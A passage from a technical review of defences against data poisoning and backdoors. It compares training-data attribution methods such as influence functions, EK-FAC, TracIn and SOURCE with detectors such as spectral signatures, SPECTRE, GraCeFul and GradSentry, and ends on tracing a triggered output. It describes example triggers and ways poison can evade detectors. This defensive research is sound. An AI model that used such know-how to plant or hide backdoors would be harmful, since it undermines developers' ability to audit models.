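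In most experiments, the researchers saved six checkpoints and grouped them into early, middle and late segments. SOURCE estimates an average over random batch orders, so its user doesn't need to know at which step the model saw an example. In one test, the researchers trained a small network on pictures of clothes, retrained it several times on each of a set of random halves of the data, and compared the average outputs with each method's predictions. SOURCE had a linear datamodeling score of 0.46, compared with 0.30 for influence functions and 0.20 for TracIn, a simpler method described below. Averaging each method's estimates over ten separately trained models raised these figures to 0.53, 0.45 and 0.21. MAGIC's much higher scores come from an easier test, which removed only 1% of the data and fixed the random seed.

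Training in stages matters more to a defender, because developers usually pretrain a language model on one dataset and fine-tune it on others, and the poison may be in the first. Bae and colleagues trained a network on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then only on digits rotated by 30 degrees, and estimated how the first-stage images affected the final model's outputs on 30-degree digits. A second experiment used cartoons, photographs and sketches in the first stage and art paintings in the second. SOURCE treats each stage as a separate segment. Influence functions cannot separate the stages, so Bae and colleagues pooled the two datasets to use them. In both experiments, neither of which involved a backdoor, SOURCE made the best predictions, and its scores from a single model usually beat the other methods' averages over ten models.

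SOURCE gives an example the same score whether the model saw it at the start or the end of a segment. It is also likely to be inaccurate if the model learns a backdoor abruptly, because the gradients on the poisoned examples would change sharply within a segment. Bae and colleagues warn that gradients and curvature may change drastically when developers pretrain large transformers, the networks behind current language models. Using more segments would help but would require more computation. The practical version also uses an approximate Hessian that has no negative curvature, so in its calculations an early effect can fade or persist but never grow.

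### Influence functions

The influence function also has an older derivation that doesn't involve training steps at all. Suppose that training has reached the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the weighted average loss. The gradient is zero there:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j w_j \nabla \ell(z_j, \theta^*) = 0$$

If $w_i$ goes up slightly, the minimum has to move so that the sum stays at zero. Differentiating both sides with respect to $w_i$, at the ordinary weights of 1, gives

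$$\frac{1}{N}\nabla \ell(z_i, \theta^*) + H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dw_i} = 0$$

and solving for the movement of the minimum gives the influence on a measurement $\phi$:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_i} = -\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla\phi(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z_i, \theta^*)$$

The example's gradient moves the parameters in one direction, and the opposing gradient from the rest of the data grows faster where the loss curves more steeply. The inverse Hessian describes how far the parameters move before the two gradients balance.

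This derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Neural networks generally violate both assumptions. They have many equally good minima, which can leave $H$ without an inverse, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. In practice, people compute the formula at the final parameters and replace $H$ with $G + \lambda I$. $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which includes the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs but treats those outputs as a linear function of the parameters. For the usual loss functions, $G$ never has negative curvature, so $G + \lambda I$ has an inverse for any $\lambda > 0$.

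The formula no longer includes the order of the data or the choice of optimiser. In the previous section's one-parameter run, where the curvature is always 1, the formula ranks examples by their gradient at the last checkpoint, which puts the early and late poison in the wrong order. It is also poorly suited to poison in pretraining data. When a developer pools the pretraining and fine-tuning data, the formula treats the final model as optimal on both, although fine-tuning may have made the model worse on the pretraining data.

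### EK-FAC

For a large language model, $G$ is far too big to store. An older method called LiSSA gets around this by solving for $(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\phi$ in small steps, but this often takes thousands of steps and has to start again for every measurement. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, instead used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), on models of up to 52 billion parameters. It works as follows:

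1. Treat each layer separately and ignore any curvature that links different layers.
2. Within a layer, use the fact that the gradient for one token is a product of two vectors: the activations entering the layer and the loss gradient at its outputs. Assume that the two are statistically independent. Two small matrices, $A$ for the activations and $S$ for the output gradients, can then replace the layer's part of $G$.
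3. Find the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, the separate directions along which each varies, and combine them into directions for the whole layer.
4. Measure the average squared gradient along each combined direction and use it as the curvature there. Add $\lambda$, and divide by the result.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has four million parameters, so its part of $G$ would have 16 trillion entries. $A$ and $S$ together have 17 million entries, and step 4 adds four million curvature values.

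These matrices need fitting only once per model. Each new measurement then takes one multiplication by the approximate inverse, and most of the remaining work is computing a gradient for every training example. Those gradients don't depend on the measurement, so many measurements can share them. Grosse and colleagues compressed the gradients of hundreds of measurements, kept them in memory, and scored the training examples against all of them in a single pass.

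The pass over the data is still slow. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) estimated that scoring a billion tokens with a one-billion-parameter Llama model would take 145 hours on an H100 GPU. Batching and lower-precision arithmetic made the calculation about 2.5 times faster. Also using a 160-million-parameter model as a stand-in cut the time to 7.5 hours. Calculating the gradients for a full pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as the pretraining did.

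Grosse and colleagues scored only the parameters in the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately, and treated the attention layers as fixed. Their scores would therefore miss anything the poison changed in the attention layers. Those layers move information between tokens, and a model may rely on them to recognise a trigger of several words or to connect a trigger with a reply much later in the text. Later work, including Bae and colleagues' comparison with SOURCE, has extended the calculation to attention layers. Grosse and colleagues also expect influence functions to miss strongly nonlinear changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits, and learning a backdoor could be one of these changes.

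### TracIn

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoided the Hessian altogether. Their method, TracIn, starts from a single training step. If the model takes a step of size $\eta_t$ on example $i$ alone, the measurement changes by approximately

$$-\eta_t\, \nabla\phi(\theta_t)^\top \nabla\ell(z_i, \theta_t)$$

When the measurement is the loss on a suspicious output, an example whose gradient points the same way as that loss's gradient makes the output more likely. The ideal version of TracIn adds up these changes over every step that used the example. As Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, it assumes batches of one example and plain gradient descent, neither of which is realistic. The practical version adds up over saved checkpoints instead:

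$$\text{TracIn}(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{C} \eta_k\, \nabla\phi(\theta_k)^\top \nabla\ell(z_i, \theta_k)$$

The sign is reversed here, so a positive score means the example lowered the loss. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) states the further assumption that the model sees every example once between consecutive checkpoints. Every checkpoint contributes to an example's score, whether or not the model had seen the example by then.

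TracIn counts the change in the measurement when the model took a step on the example, but not the effect of later steps, which may have undone or amplified that change. In the one-parameter run, the ideal version gives the poison a larger effect when it comes first (2.5) than when it comes last (2.125), although only 0.625 of that 2.5 remains at the end. TracIn is therefore likely to overestimate early poison whose effect later clean data has mostly undone.

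Another problem, noted in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, is that unusual examples with very large gradients get exaggerated scores. These may well include poisoned examples while the model is still learning the backdoor, but they also include garbled text, mislabeled examples and text in rare languages. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients removes this bias, but it also removes any help that large gradients gave the defender.

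TracIn's scores also depend heavily on which checkpoints the developer saved. Late checkpoints add almost nothing to the score for a well-learned backdoor, because the gradient of its loss is close to zero by then. Checkpoints from when the model was learning the backdoor are probably the most informative.

TracIn is still sometimes a better choice than influence functions. Bae and colleagues trained networks for only three passes over data with 30% of the labels or target values corrupted. TracIn predicted the effects of removing data better than influence functions did, although SOURCE was better than both. This makes sense because influence functions assume that a network is at a minimum, and these networks were far from one.

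### Bayesian influence functions

Another way to avoid inverting the Hessian is to shake the finished model slightly and see which losses rise and fall together. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) draws many sets of parameters at random from the neighbourhood of the trained parameters $\theta^*$, with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\beta L(\theta) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta - \theta^*\|^2\right)$$

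where $L$ is the training loss, $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling avoids parameters with a high loss, and $\gamma$ how closely it stays to the trained model. To draw the samples, the program takes ordinary gradient steps with random noise added and a pull back towards $\theta^*$. At each draw it records the loss on every training example of interest and the value of the measurement. The influence is the negative of their covariance:

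$$\text{BIF}(i) = -\,\text{Cov}\big(\ell(z_i, \theta),\, \phi(\theta)\big)$$

If a poisoned example and a suspicious output depend on the same parameters, disturbing those parameters should change both losses in the same direction. For small disturbances, the covariance between the two losses is close to $\nabla\ell^\top(\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}\nabla\phi$, so measuring it is another way to estimate the damped influence function. This method doesn't assume that layers are independent, and it works for any architecture. The 2025 paper reports that it scales to models with billions of parameters and is as accurate as the best classical approximations.

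Like those of any influence function computed from the final model, the scores don't reflect the order of the training data. They also have random error, which matters when poison is rare. With 1,000 independent draws, the correlation between two unrelated losses has a standard error of about 0.03, so almost 800 of a million unrelated training examples would have a correlation above 0.1 by chance. The real error is larger because successive draws resemble each other. The method must also recompute every example's loss for each draw, whereas EK-FAC needs one gradient per example. It is therefore better suited to checking a short list of suspect examples than to searching a whole training set, and the 2025 paper also recommends it for targeted questions.

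Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, found that when the parameters change, losses tend to vary more on anomalous inputs than on others. This variation can dominate a covariance, so by default their method uses the correlation, which ignores the size of the variation. The method compares new inputs with a trusted set and doesn't need the training data.

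### The dispute over reliability

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested influence functions by training a finished model a little longer without one example, then comparing the change in a test loss with the predicted change. On a tiny network for classifying iris flowers, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97 when training included weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero, and 0.51 when it did not. Widening a network of this type from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. For handwritten digits, it was 0.87 with a network of 2,600 parameters but 0.22 with ResNet-50, a much deeper network. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, correlations were below 0.15.

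On a small digit network trained with weight decay, the estimates were much more accurate for the training examples with the highest scores than for those ranked lower. This is encouraging for a defender, who mostly cares about the highest-scoring examples. Even for those examples, however, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

The ImageNet experiment also revealed a problem with the test itself. When Basu and colleagues trained the model for two more passes over the data without removing any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change of that size could easily hide the effect of removing one of 1.2 million images.

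Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accepted that influence functions predict retraining poorly and looked for the reasons. They split the mismatch into five parts:

- Retraining starts from the initial parameters, while the influence function describes changes around the final ones.
- Damping holds the parameters close to where they are.
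- The model had not finished training, so further training changes it even if no example is missing.
- The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
- The program solves for the inverse Hessian only approximately.

The first three accounted for most of the mismatch in every neural network they tested. These are differences between two quantities, and a better algorithm would not remove them. Bae, Ng and colleagues therefore defined the quantity that influence functions do approximate, which they named the proximal Bregman response function. For removing an example $z$, it is the set of parameters that minimises

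$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} D_j(\theta, \theta^s) \;-\; \epsilon\,\ell(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$$

where $\theta^s$ are the final parameters and $\epsilon = 1/N$. The first term penalises any change in the model's predictions on the training data. With the usual losses, it amounts to training on the same inputs with the model's own predictions as the labels. The second term raises the loss on $z$, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. The result is a finished model that has unlearned one example while changing as little else as possible.

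They deleted one random example at a time from a set of handwritten digits, 20 times for each of five networks, and compared the influence estimates with three alternatives. The estimates' rank correlation was between −0.08 and 0.12 with retraining from scratch, between −0.51 and 0.58 with continuing training from the finished model, and between 0.52 and 0.99 with the new function.

This account has since become common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a classical way to avoid the unrealistic assumptions, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss-Newton formula as the exact influence for the modified objective. Grosse and colleagues also used the new function as their standard of accuracy, but they did not test how well it captures the effects of training. On a language model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC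 agreed with the function about as well as LiSSA did, and both agreed with it better than multiplying gradients without the Hessian.

Such scores are useful to a defender who wants to know which examples support a bad output in the current model. They are weaker evidence about what will happen if the defender deletes an example and retrains. The first term also preserves the model's predictions on all the other poisoned examples, so each one may look unimportant while the others remain in the training data.

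The derivation of SOURCE allows a more favourable view of influence functions when training is random. If influence functions are roughly SOURCE with one segment, they estimate an example's average effect over many possible batch orders, which noise can hide in any single retraining. In the experiments with SOURCE, every method's score dropped sharply when only one example was removed, even with averaging over several retrainings. Influence functions predicted single removals well for linear models solved exactly, which don't have this noise. Tests that remove one example from a large neural network may therefore make the methods look worse than they are. Removing the highest-ranked examples together and retraining several times would be more informative. Bae and colleagues did this for individual test predictions in 2024, and removing the examples SOURCE ranked highest changed more predictions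 than removing those ranked highest by other methods.

Coalson and colleagues ran a similar test for a broader behaviour, with much less success. They used EK-FAC to find the training examples that most encouraged toxic text, removed them, and retrained a 160-million-parameter language model from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33%, but the model became noticeably worse at ordinary text. High-scoring documents often contained common tokens unrelated to toxicity, such as punctuation and "the". Their method worked after changes that included subtracting each example's influence on harmless outputs and scoring individual tokens. A few hundred poisoned documents with one purpose might be easier to isolate than toxic text, which is spread throughout a web corpus. But a search for poison would probably also find many documents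 that affect text in general, so deleting data based on raw influence scores is risky.

The table compares the methods with full differentiation, for a defender deciding what to save during training.

| Method | Checkpoints needed | Does data order count? | Does the optimiser count? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step, stored or recomputed | Yes | Yes | Three to five times the training compute, per measurement |
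| SOURCE | A few (usually six in the experiments) | Only between segments | Approximately | About the cost of influence functions, once per checkpoint |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | Final model only | No | No | Fitting the curvature, then one gradient per training example, shared between measurements |
| TracIn | A few | No | Learning rate only | One gradient per training example at each checkpoint |
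| Bayesian influence functions | Final model only | No | No | One loss per training example at each of many random draws |

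## Statistical traces that poison leaves in representations and gradients

A defender can also look for poison without estimating how any example affected the model. A model with a backdoor must respond to something in the poisoned examples that clean examples lack, and this difference may appear in the model's representations of those examples. In a language model, it may appear in the examples' gradients even before the model trains on the suspect data. Detectors that look for these traces don't need a measurement of the model's behavior, so a defender can use them without having seen the model misbehave. They also take far less computation than differentiating through the training run.

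### Spectral signatures

Suppose an attacker adds a coloured pixel to some pictures of trucks and labels them as deer. The network learns to recognise real deer by their features and the mislabelled trucks by the pixel. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, argued that training tends to amplify the pixel's signal because it is such a reliable clue to the label. The trucks then form a separate group among the representations of the deer class. This affects the covariance matrix, which describes how much the representations vary in each direction, and Tran and colleagues call the effect a spectral signature. They look for it as follows:

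1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. For one class at a time, compute the representation $r_i$ of every training example and subtract the class average $\bar r$.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which these centred representations vary most (their top singular vector).
4. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction, $\left((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\right)^2$.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain from scratch. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples that the defender expects.

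Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class and $\Delta$ the difference between the average poisoned and average clean representation. The covariance of the whole class is

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The last term adds variance only along $\Delta$, the direction that separates the two groups. If neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, the method is sure to work when

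$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

"Work" means that some threshold on the projection leaves less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each group on the wrong side. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant that could replace the 6. It shows why rare poison is harder to find. To meet it, the gap between the averages has to be about 11 standard deviations when 5% of the class is poisoned, and 24 when 1% is. Attacks can succeed at the lower rate. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports a 100% attack success rate on models of computer code with 1% of the data poisoned.

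### When natural variation hides the poison

Take a class of 950 clean and 50 poisoned examples whose representations have only two coordinates. Both groups have a variance of 1 in each coordinate, and the poison is shifted by 12 along the second. The variance of the whole class is 1 along the first coordinate and

$$1 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 12^2 = 7.84$$

along the second, so the second is the top direction. The class average lies at 0.6 on it. An example at the centre of the clean group gets a score of $0.6^2 = 0.36$, and one at the centre of the poisoned group gets $11.4^2 \approx 130$. The defender removes the 75 highest-scoring examples, which include all 50 poisoned ones and 25 clean ones.

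Now suppose that both groups vary much more along the first coordinate, with a variance of 25, perhaps because it reflects the background of the picture. The poisoned examples are still 12 standard deviations from the clean ones along the second coordinate, but the total variance along that coordinate is only 7.84. The top direction is therefore the first coordinate, on which the two groups look the same. The 75 highest scores would include about four poisoned examples, as a random choice would.

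Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small mark (a single pixel, an X or an L). In most runs, one round of removal left fewer than ten of these images in the data, and often none. The worst case they highlight left 57 of 250, but after retraining the attack succeeded only 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a network trained only on clean data. The same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poison, which supports the idea that the network has to amplify the signal first. When Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class to increase its natural variation, the method still removed all but a few poisoned images.

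Spectral signatures did less well in later tests. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) used the same dataset, type of network and removal rule, with one-pixel triggers on trucks labelled as deer. Spectral signatures removed the backdoor when there were 500 poisoned images but had almost no effect when there were 250. With 125, the defence raised the attack success rate from 63% to 83%, because it removed clean deer images and left the poison as a larger share of the class. The 2018 results therefore seem to depend on the trigger and classes, which a defender can't choose.

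### Activation clustering

Spectral signatures removes examples from every class, poisoned or not, and the defender has to guess how many to remove. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method that avoids both problems. It also trains on the suspect data and takes the representations of one class, here from the last hidden layer. It compresses each representation to ten numbers and divides the class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each example to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

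K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues tried three rules:

- Compare the sizes. In their tests, clean classes split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85/15.
- Compute the silhouette score, which is high when the clusters are compact and far apart. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and poisoned ones usually more, but two poisoned classes scored 0.10 and 0.09.
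- Train a new model without one cluster and use it to classify that cluster. Clean examples mostly get the label they already had, and poisoned ones mostly get the label of the class they came from.

The last rule was the most reliable, but it requires another training run. It also shows where the poison came from, so the defender can correct the labels and continue training instead of starting again. On handwritten digits, this repair took 14 passes over the corrected examples, while full retraining took 80 passes over all the data.

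With 10% of each digit class poisoned, the clusters separated poison from clean data with 99.97% accuracy, while clustering the raw images reached 58.6%. The method also worked on text. Chen and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them as negative, and the smaller cluster contained exactly the poisoned reviews. To test whether a varied class would split along its natural divisions instead, they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class. Accuracy stayed above 99.8%. They suggest this is because the network never had to learn to distinguish digits with the same label.

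All these triggers were easy to see. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), grouping examples into two clusters can separate the poison perfectly on digits and CIFAR-10 when the trigger is visible, but not when it is subtle. Fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions, with the number of clusters chosen automatically, improves the results for subtle triggers.

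### SPECTRE

SPECTRE, a defence by Hayase and colleagues, handles the case where natural variation hides the poison. It estimates the mean and covariance of the clean examples, then whitens the representations, which means rescaling them so that clean data would have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the two-coordinate example, whitening divides the first coordinate by 5 and leaves the second unchanged. The variances become 1 and 7.84, so the poison again lies in the direction of greatest variance.

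However, the defender doesn't know which examples are clean. Whitening with the covariance of the whole class would divide the second coordinate by $\sqrt{7.84}$ as well. Every direction would then have a variance of 1, and none would stand out. SPECTRE instead uses a robust estimator, which is designed to recover the covariance of the majority even if a small share of the data is corrupt. Of the 250 poisoned images in the one-pixel attack, the method caught 131 without whitening, 203 with ordinary whitening and 249 with robust whitening.

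Robust estimation needs many more examples than dimensions. The representations had 4,096 dimensions and each class had only 5,000 clean images, so SPECTRE first projects the data onto its top $k$ directions. No single $k$ worked for every attack. If $k$ is too small, the projection may lose the direction that separates poisoned examples from clean ones, and if it is too large, the covariance estimate becomes unreliable. SPECTRE therefore tries many values and keeps the one for which the whitened data look most anomalous after it has removed the suspected examples.

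An attacker may also spread the poison over several directions by giving different groups of images different triggers. SPECTRE's final score takes this into account. With $h_i$ for a whitened representation and $\tilde\Sigma$ for the covariance of all the whitened data,

$$\tau_i = \frac{h_i^\top Q\, h_i}{\text{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\| - 1}\right)$$

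If $\alpha = 0$, every direction counts equally and the score is the squared length of $h_i$, up to a constant. As $\alpha$ grows, the score depends more and more on the top direction. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$. In one test with 500 poisoned images, scoring by the top direction alone missed 118 of them, scoring by squared length missed three, and the combined score missed none.

The table shows the attack success rate after each defence in their tests. In the two-pixel attack, each poisoned image contains one of two pixels and the test images contain both.

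| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Two pixels | 500 | 98.7% | 91.4% | 90.1% | 0.0% |
| Faint stripes | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |

The comparison somewhat disadvantages activation clustering because Hayase and colleagues removed only a fixed number of randomly chosen images from a cluster, although they told the defender which cluster to clean. SPECTRE also found all the poisoned images in label-consistent attacks, including an attack with 125 poisoned images where spectral signatures found only one.

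SPECTRE still requires an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned, and it doesn't work on every dataset. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on small synthetic training sets designed to replace much larger ones. SPECTRE separated the poison for pictures of house numbers but not for CIFAR-10.

*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui et al., 2024) tested the two older methods, activation clustering and spectral signatures, against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, one at a time. The average attack success rate was 79% without a defence, 66% after activation clustering and 22% after spectral signatures. On traffic signs, with six attacks and no further tuning, the corresponding rates were 74%, 60% and 51%. The paper then combined all the attacks in one training set, as might happen if several people poisoned the same web data. Spectral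 signatures was the best existing defence on CIFAR-10 in this test, but three of the seven backdoors still worked almost every time.

Their own detector, BaDLoss, instead records each example's loss over 30 passes through the data and compares the curve with those of 250 images in a trusted set. The network learned some backdoors faster than clean images and others more slowly, so a detector that flags only examples learned quickly, as some earlier ones did, would miss part of the poison. With all the attacks present, BaDLoss lowered the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to 8%, but it discarded 40% of the training data to do so.

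### Gradients of language models

These methods mostly work class by class, but a language model that writes free text has no classes. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) instead applied spectral signatures to the representations of the whole dataset. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* that CUBE, which clusters representations, caught all the poison for question answering but also removed a large amount of clean data. CUBE also requires training on the suspect data first.

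GraCeFul instead uses the gradient each example would contribute at the start of fine-tuning, so the defender needs only the model they were about to fine-tune.

1. For each example, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the output layer, the matrix that turns the model's last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of waves (image compression uses the same transform), and keep the 1/64 of the result with the lowest frequencies.
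3. Compress this to 32 numbers.
4. Divide the examples into two clusters and discard the smaller one.

Wu and colleagues reason that a backdoor is a simple rule that maps many inputs to one output, and that models learn such rules mostly through low frequencies. It's unclear what a frequency means here, since the order of tokens in a vocabulary largely reflects how the tokenizer was built. The transform may just be a good way to compress the gradient, but the clusters separated well. The researchers poisoned 10% of four question-answering datasets with three attacks and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. The attack success rate was between 82% and 99% without a defence, and 0% with GraCeFul for all 12 combinations of dataset and attack.

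On one dataset, WebQA, GraCeFul missed about 40 of the 340 poisoned examples. Those 40 were apparently too few to keep the backdoor working. However, the test counted an attack as successful only if the model reproduced the attacker's reply exactly, so the true attack success rate could be higher.

### GradSentry

A method that discards the smaller of two clusters removes data even when there is no poison, and it removes the wrong cluster when most of the data is poisoned. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid clustering by giving each example a score of its own. They published the method in May 2026. It also starts from the output-layer gradient, which for a language model is a sum over tokens:

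$$\nabla_W \ell = \sum_t (p_t - e_t)\, h_t^\top$$

The vector $h_t$ is the hidden state from which the model predicts token $t$, $p_t$ holds the predicted probabilities, and $e_t$ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. To save time, the program keeps only the first eighth of the rows and columns. It then computes the 16 largest singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_{16}$, which measure how strongly the gradient acts along its main directions. The score is their normalised entropy:

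$$q_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{16} \sigma_l}, \qquad \bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} q_j \log q_j$$

The score is 0 if one direction has all the weight and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. For example, with four singular values (and $\log 4$ in place of $\log 16$), the values 97, 1, 1 and 1 would give 0.12, and 40, 30, 20 and 10 would give 0.92. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples score higher than clean ones. Their explanation is that a clean example mostly strengthens directions the model already uses, while a poisoned one makes the model learn the trigger as well as the normal task.

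The program sets the threshold by fitting a smooth curve to the distribution of scores and taking the lowest point between the peak nearest 0 and the peak nearest 1. If the curve doesn't have two clear peaks, the program uses 0.7. This fallback looks risky because the best threshold was around 0.8 for some other language models and for Llama-2-7B on WebQA.

The main tests used Llama-2-7B with the same four datasets and 10% poison. WebQA has 3,401 training examples and the others have 5,000 each. There were four attacks, with these triggers:

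- rare strings such as "cf" in the question
- a fixed sentence about having watched a 3D film
- different trigger words in two parts of the prompt
- a rewrite of the whole input in the style of the Bible

GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and the attack success rate was 0% after filtering. The table compares it with GraCeFul in the same tests. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so when recall is 100%, a lower F1 means that more of the flagged examples are clean. Ranges cover the four attacks, and the last two columns come from a separate test on data with no poison.

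| Dataset | GraCeFul recall | GradSentry recall | GraCeFul F1 | GradSentry F1 | Clean data kept, GraCeFul | Clean data kept, GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 89–90% | 100% | 94–95% | 70–73% | 52% | 89% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8–99.9% | 96% | 99.9% |
| CoQA | 99–100% | 100% | 99.5–100% | 99.6–99.7% | 78% | 99.9% |
| NQ | 98–99.6% | 100% | 99–99.8% | 97–98% | 92% | 99.4% |

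GradSentry's F1 of 70–73% on WebQA means that it discarded between 246 and 295 clean examples (8–10% of the clean data) along with the 340 poisoned ones. The fine-tuned model's accuracy changed by less than two percentage points, but discarding clean examples would do more harm if they were the only ones of their kind.

GradSentry detected every poisoned example at every poisoning rate tested, from 1% to 90%. Its F1 averaged 82% when at most 5% of the data was poisoned, because precision falls as poison becomes rarer. Performance also depended on which layer's gradient was used. With a middle layer's gradient, the automatic threshold gave an F1 of 18.2%, the same as flagging the entire dataset.

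A simpler explanation for these results is that GradSentry may partly be detecting long answers. In every attack, the poisoned answer ended with the same sentence telling the user to click a link for more information. Each token adds one rank-one term to the gradient, so a sum of two such terms has at most two nonzero singular values. If the loss covers only the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, a clean two-token answer can score at most $\log 2 / \log 16 = 0.25$, while an answer with a dozen extra tokens can score much higher. A backdoor that replaced one short answer with another would test this explanation, but none of these experiments included one.

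In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues did test one adaptive attacker, who tries to make the poison's gradient look ordinary by adding harmless sentences to the prompt and putting the first half, or the first 70%, of the correct answer before the malicious sentence. GradSentry still caught every poisoned example on all four datasets. However, the attack left the malicious sentence intact, so it did not test the answer-length explanation either. They also describe a stronger attacker, who would search directly for low-entropy poison that still installs the backdoor, but leave it for future work.

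### How a trace differs from an effect

Unlike unrolled sensitivity, a trace-based score does not estimate how an example changed the model. GradSentry's entropy, for instance, stays the same if the gradient becomes ten times larger or reverses sign, so an example with a strong effect and one with almost none can get the same score. The defender cannot predict the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up their scores, and has to retrain to find out. The defender may also discard unusual but harmless data, as happened with the outlier detectors in Hara and colleagues' image experiments.

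GradSentry's advantage is speed. It takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a seven-billion-parameter model and runs once, before fine-tuning. MAGIC needs a measurement to start from, and each measurement takes more compute than training the model did.

Most of these detectors assume that the majority of the data is clean. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE look for a minority that differs from the rest, and GraCeFul's F1 fell to 50% or less when at least half of the data was poisoned. GradSentry is an exception because it treats high entropy as suspicious however common it is. Computing unrolled sensitivity doesn't require a clean majority either, but a defender without a trusted set usually has to judge which sensitivities are abnormal by comparing them with the rest.

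Both approaches also need the poison to be distinctive. For unrolled sensitivity, it has to affect the measurement more than clean examples do. For a trace-based detector, it has to look different in the representation or gradient being examined, which an attacker can try to prevent. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poison whose representations overlap with those of clean images in the target class. The researchers ran spectral signatures on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and specified which class to search. For most pairs of classes, it flagged 135 images, none of them poisoned.

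## Tracing an observed bad output back to the examples that caused it

A defender who has seen one triggered output knows which behaviour to look for, so they can score the training examples by their effect on that behaviour alone. Suppose a customer-service model has answered an ordinary question with an insult, and its developer has the prompt, the reply, the fine-tuning data and a few checkpoints. The developer could proceed like this:

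1. Turn the bad output into a measurement, such as the loss on the insult given the prompt.
2. Score every training example for that measurement.
3. Sort the examples by score and read the ones at the top. If they share some feature with the prompt, that feature is probably the trigger.
4. Remove the examples above a threshold and retrain.
5. Give the new model the same prompt. If it still replies with an insult, score the remaining examples again and remove more.

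The developer can use the last step to decide when to stop cleaning the data, whereas someone without a known bad output has to guess. But the step only shows that the backdoor no longer fires on this prompt, so the developer should also try other prompts that contain the suspected trigger.

### Choosing the measurement

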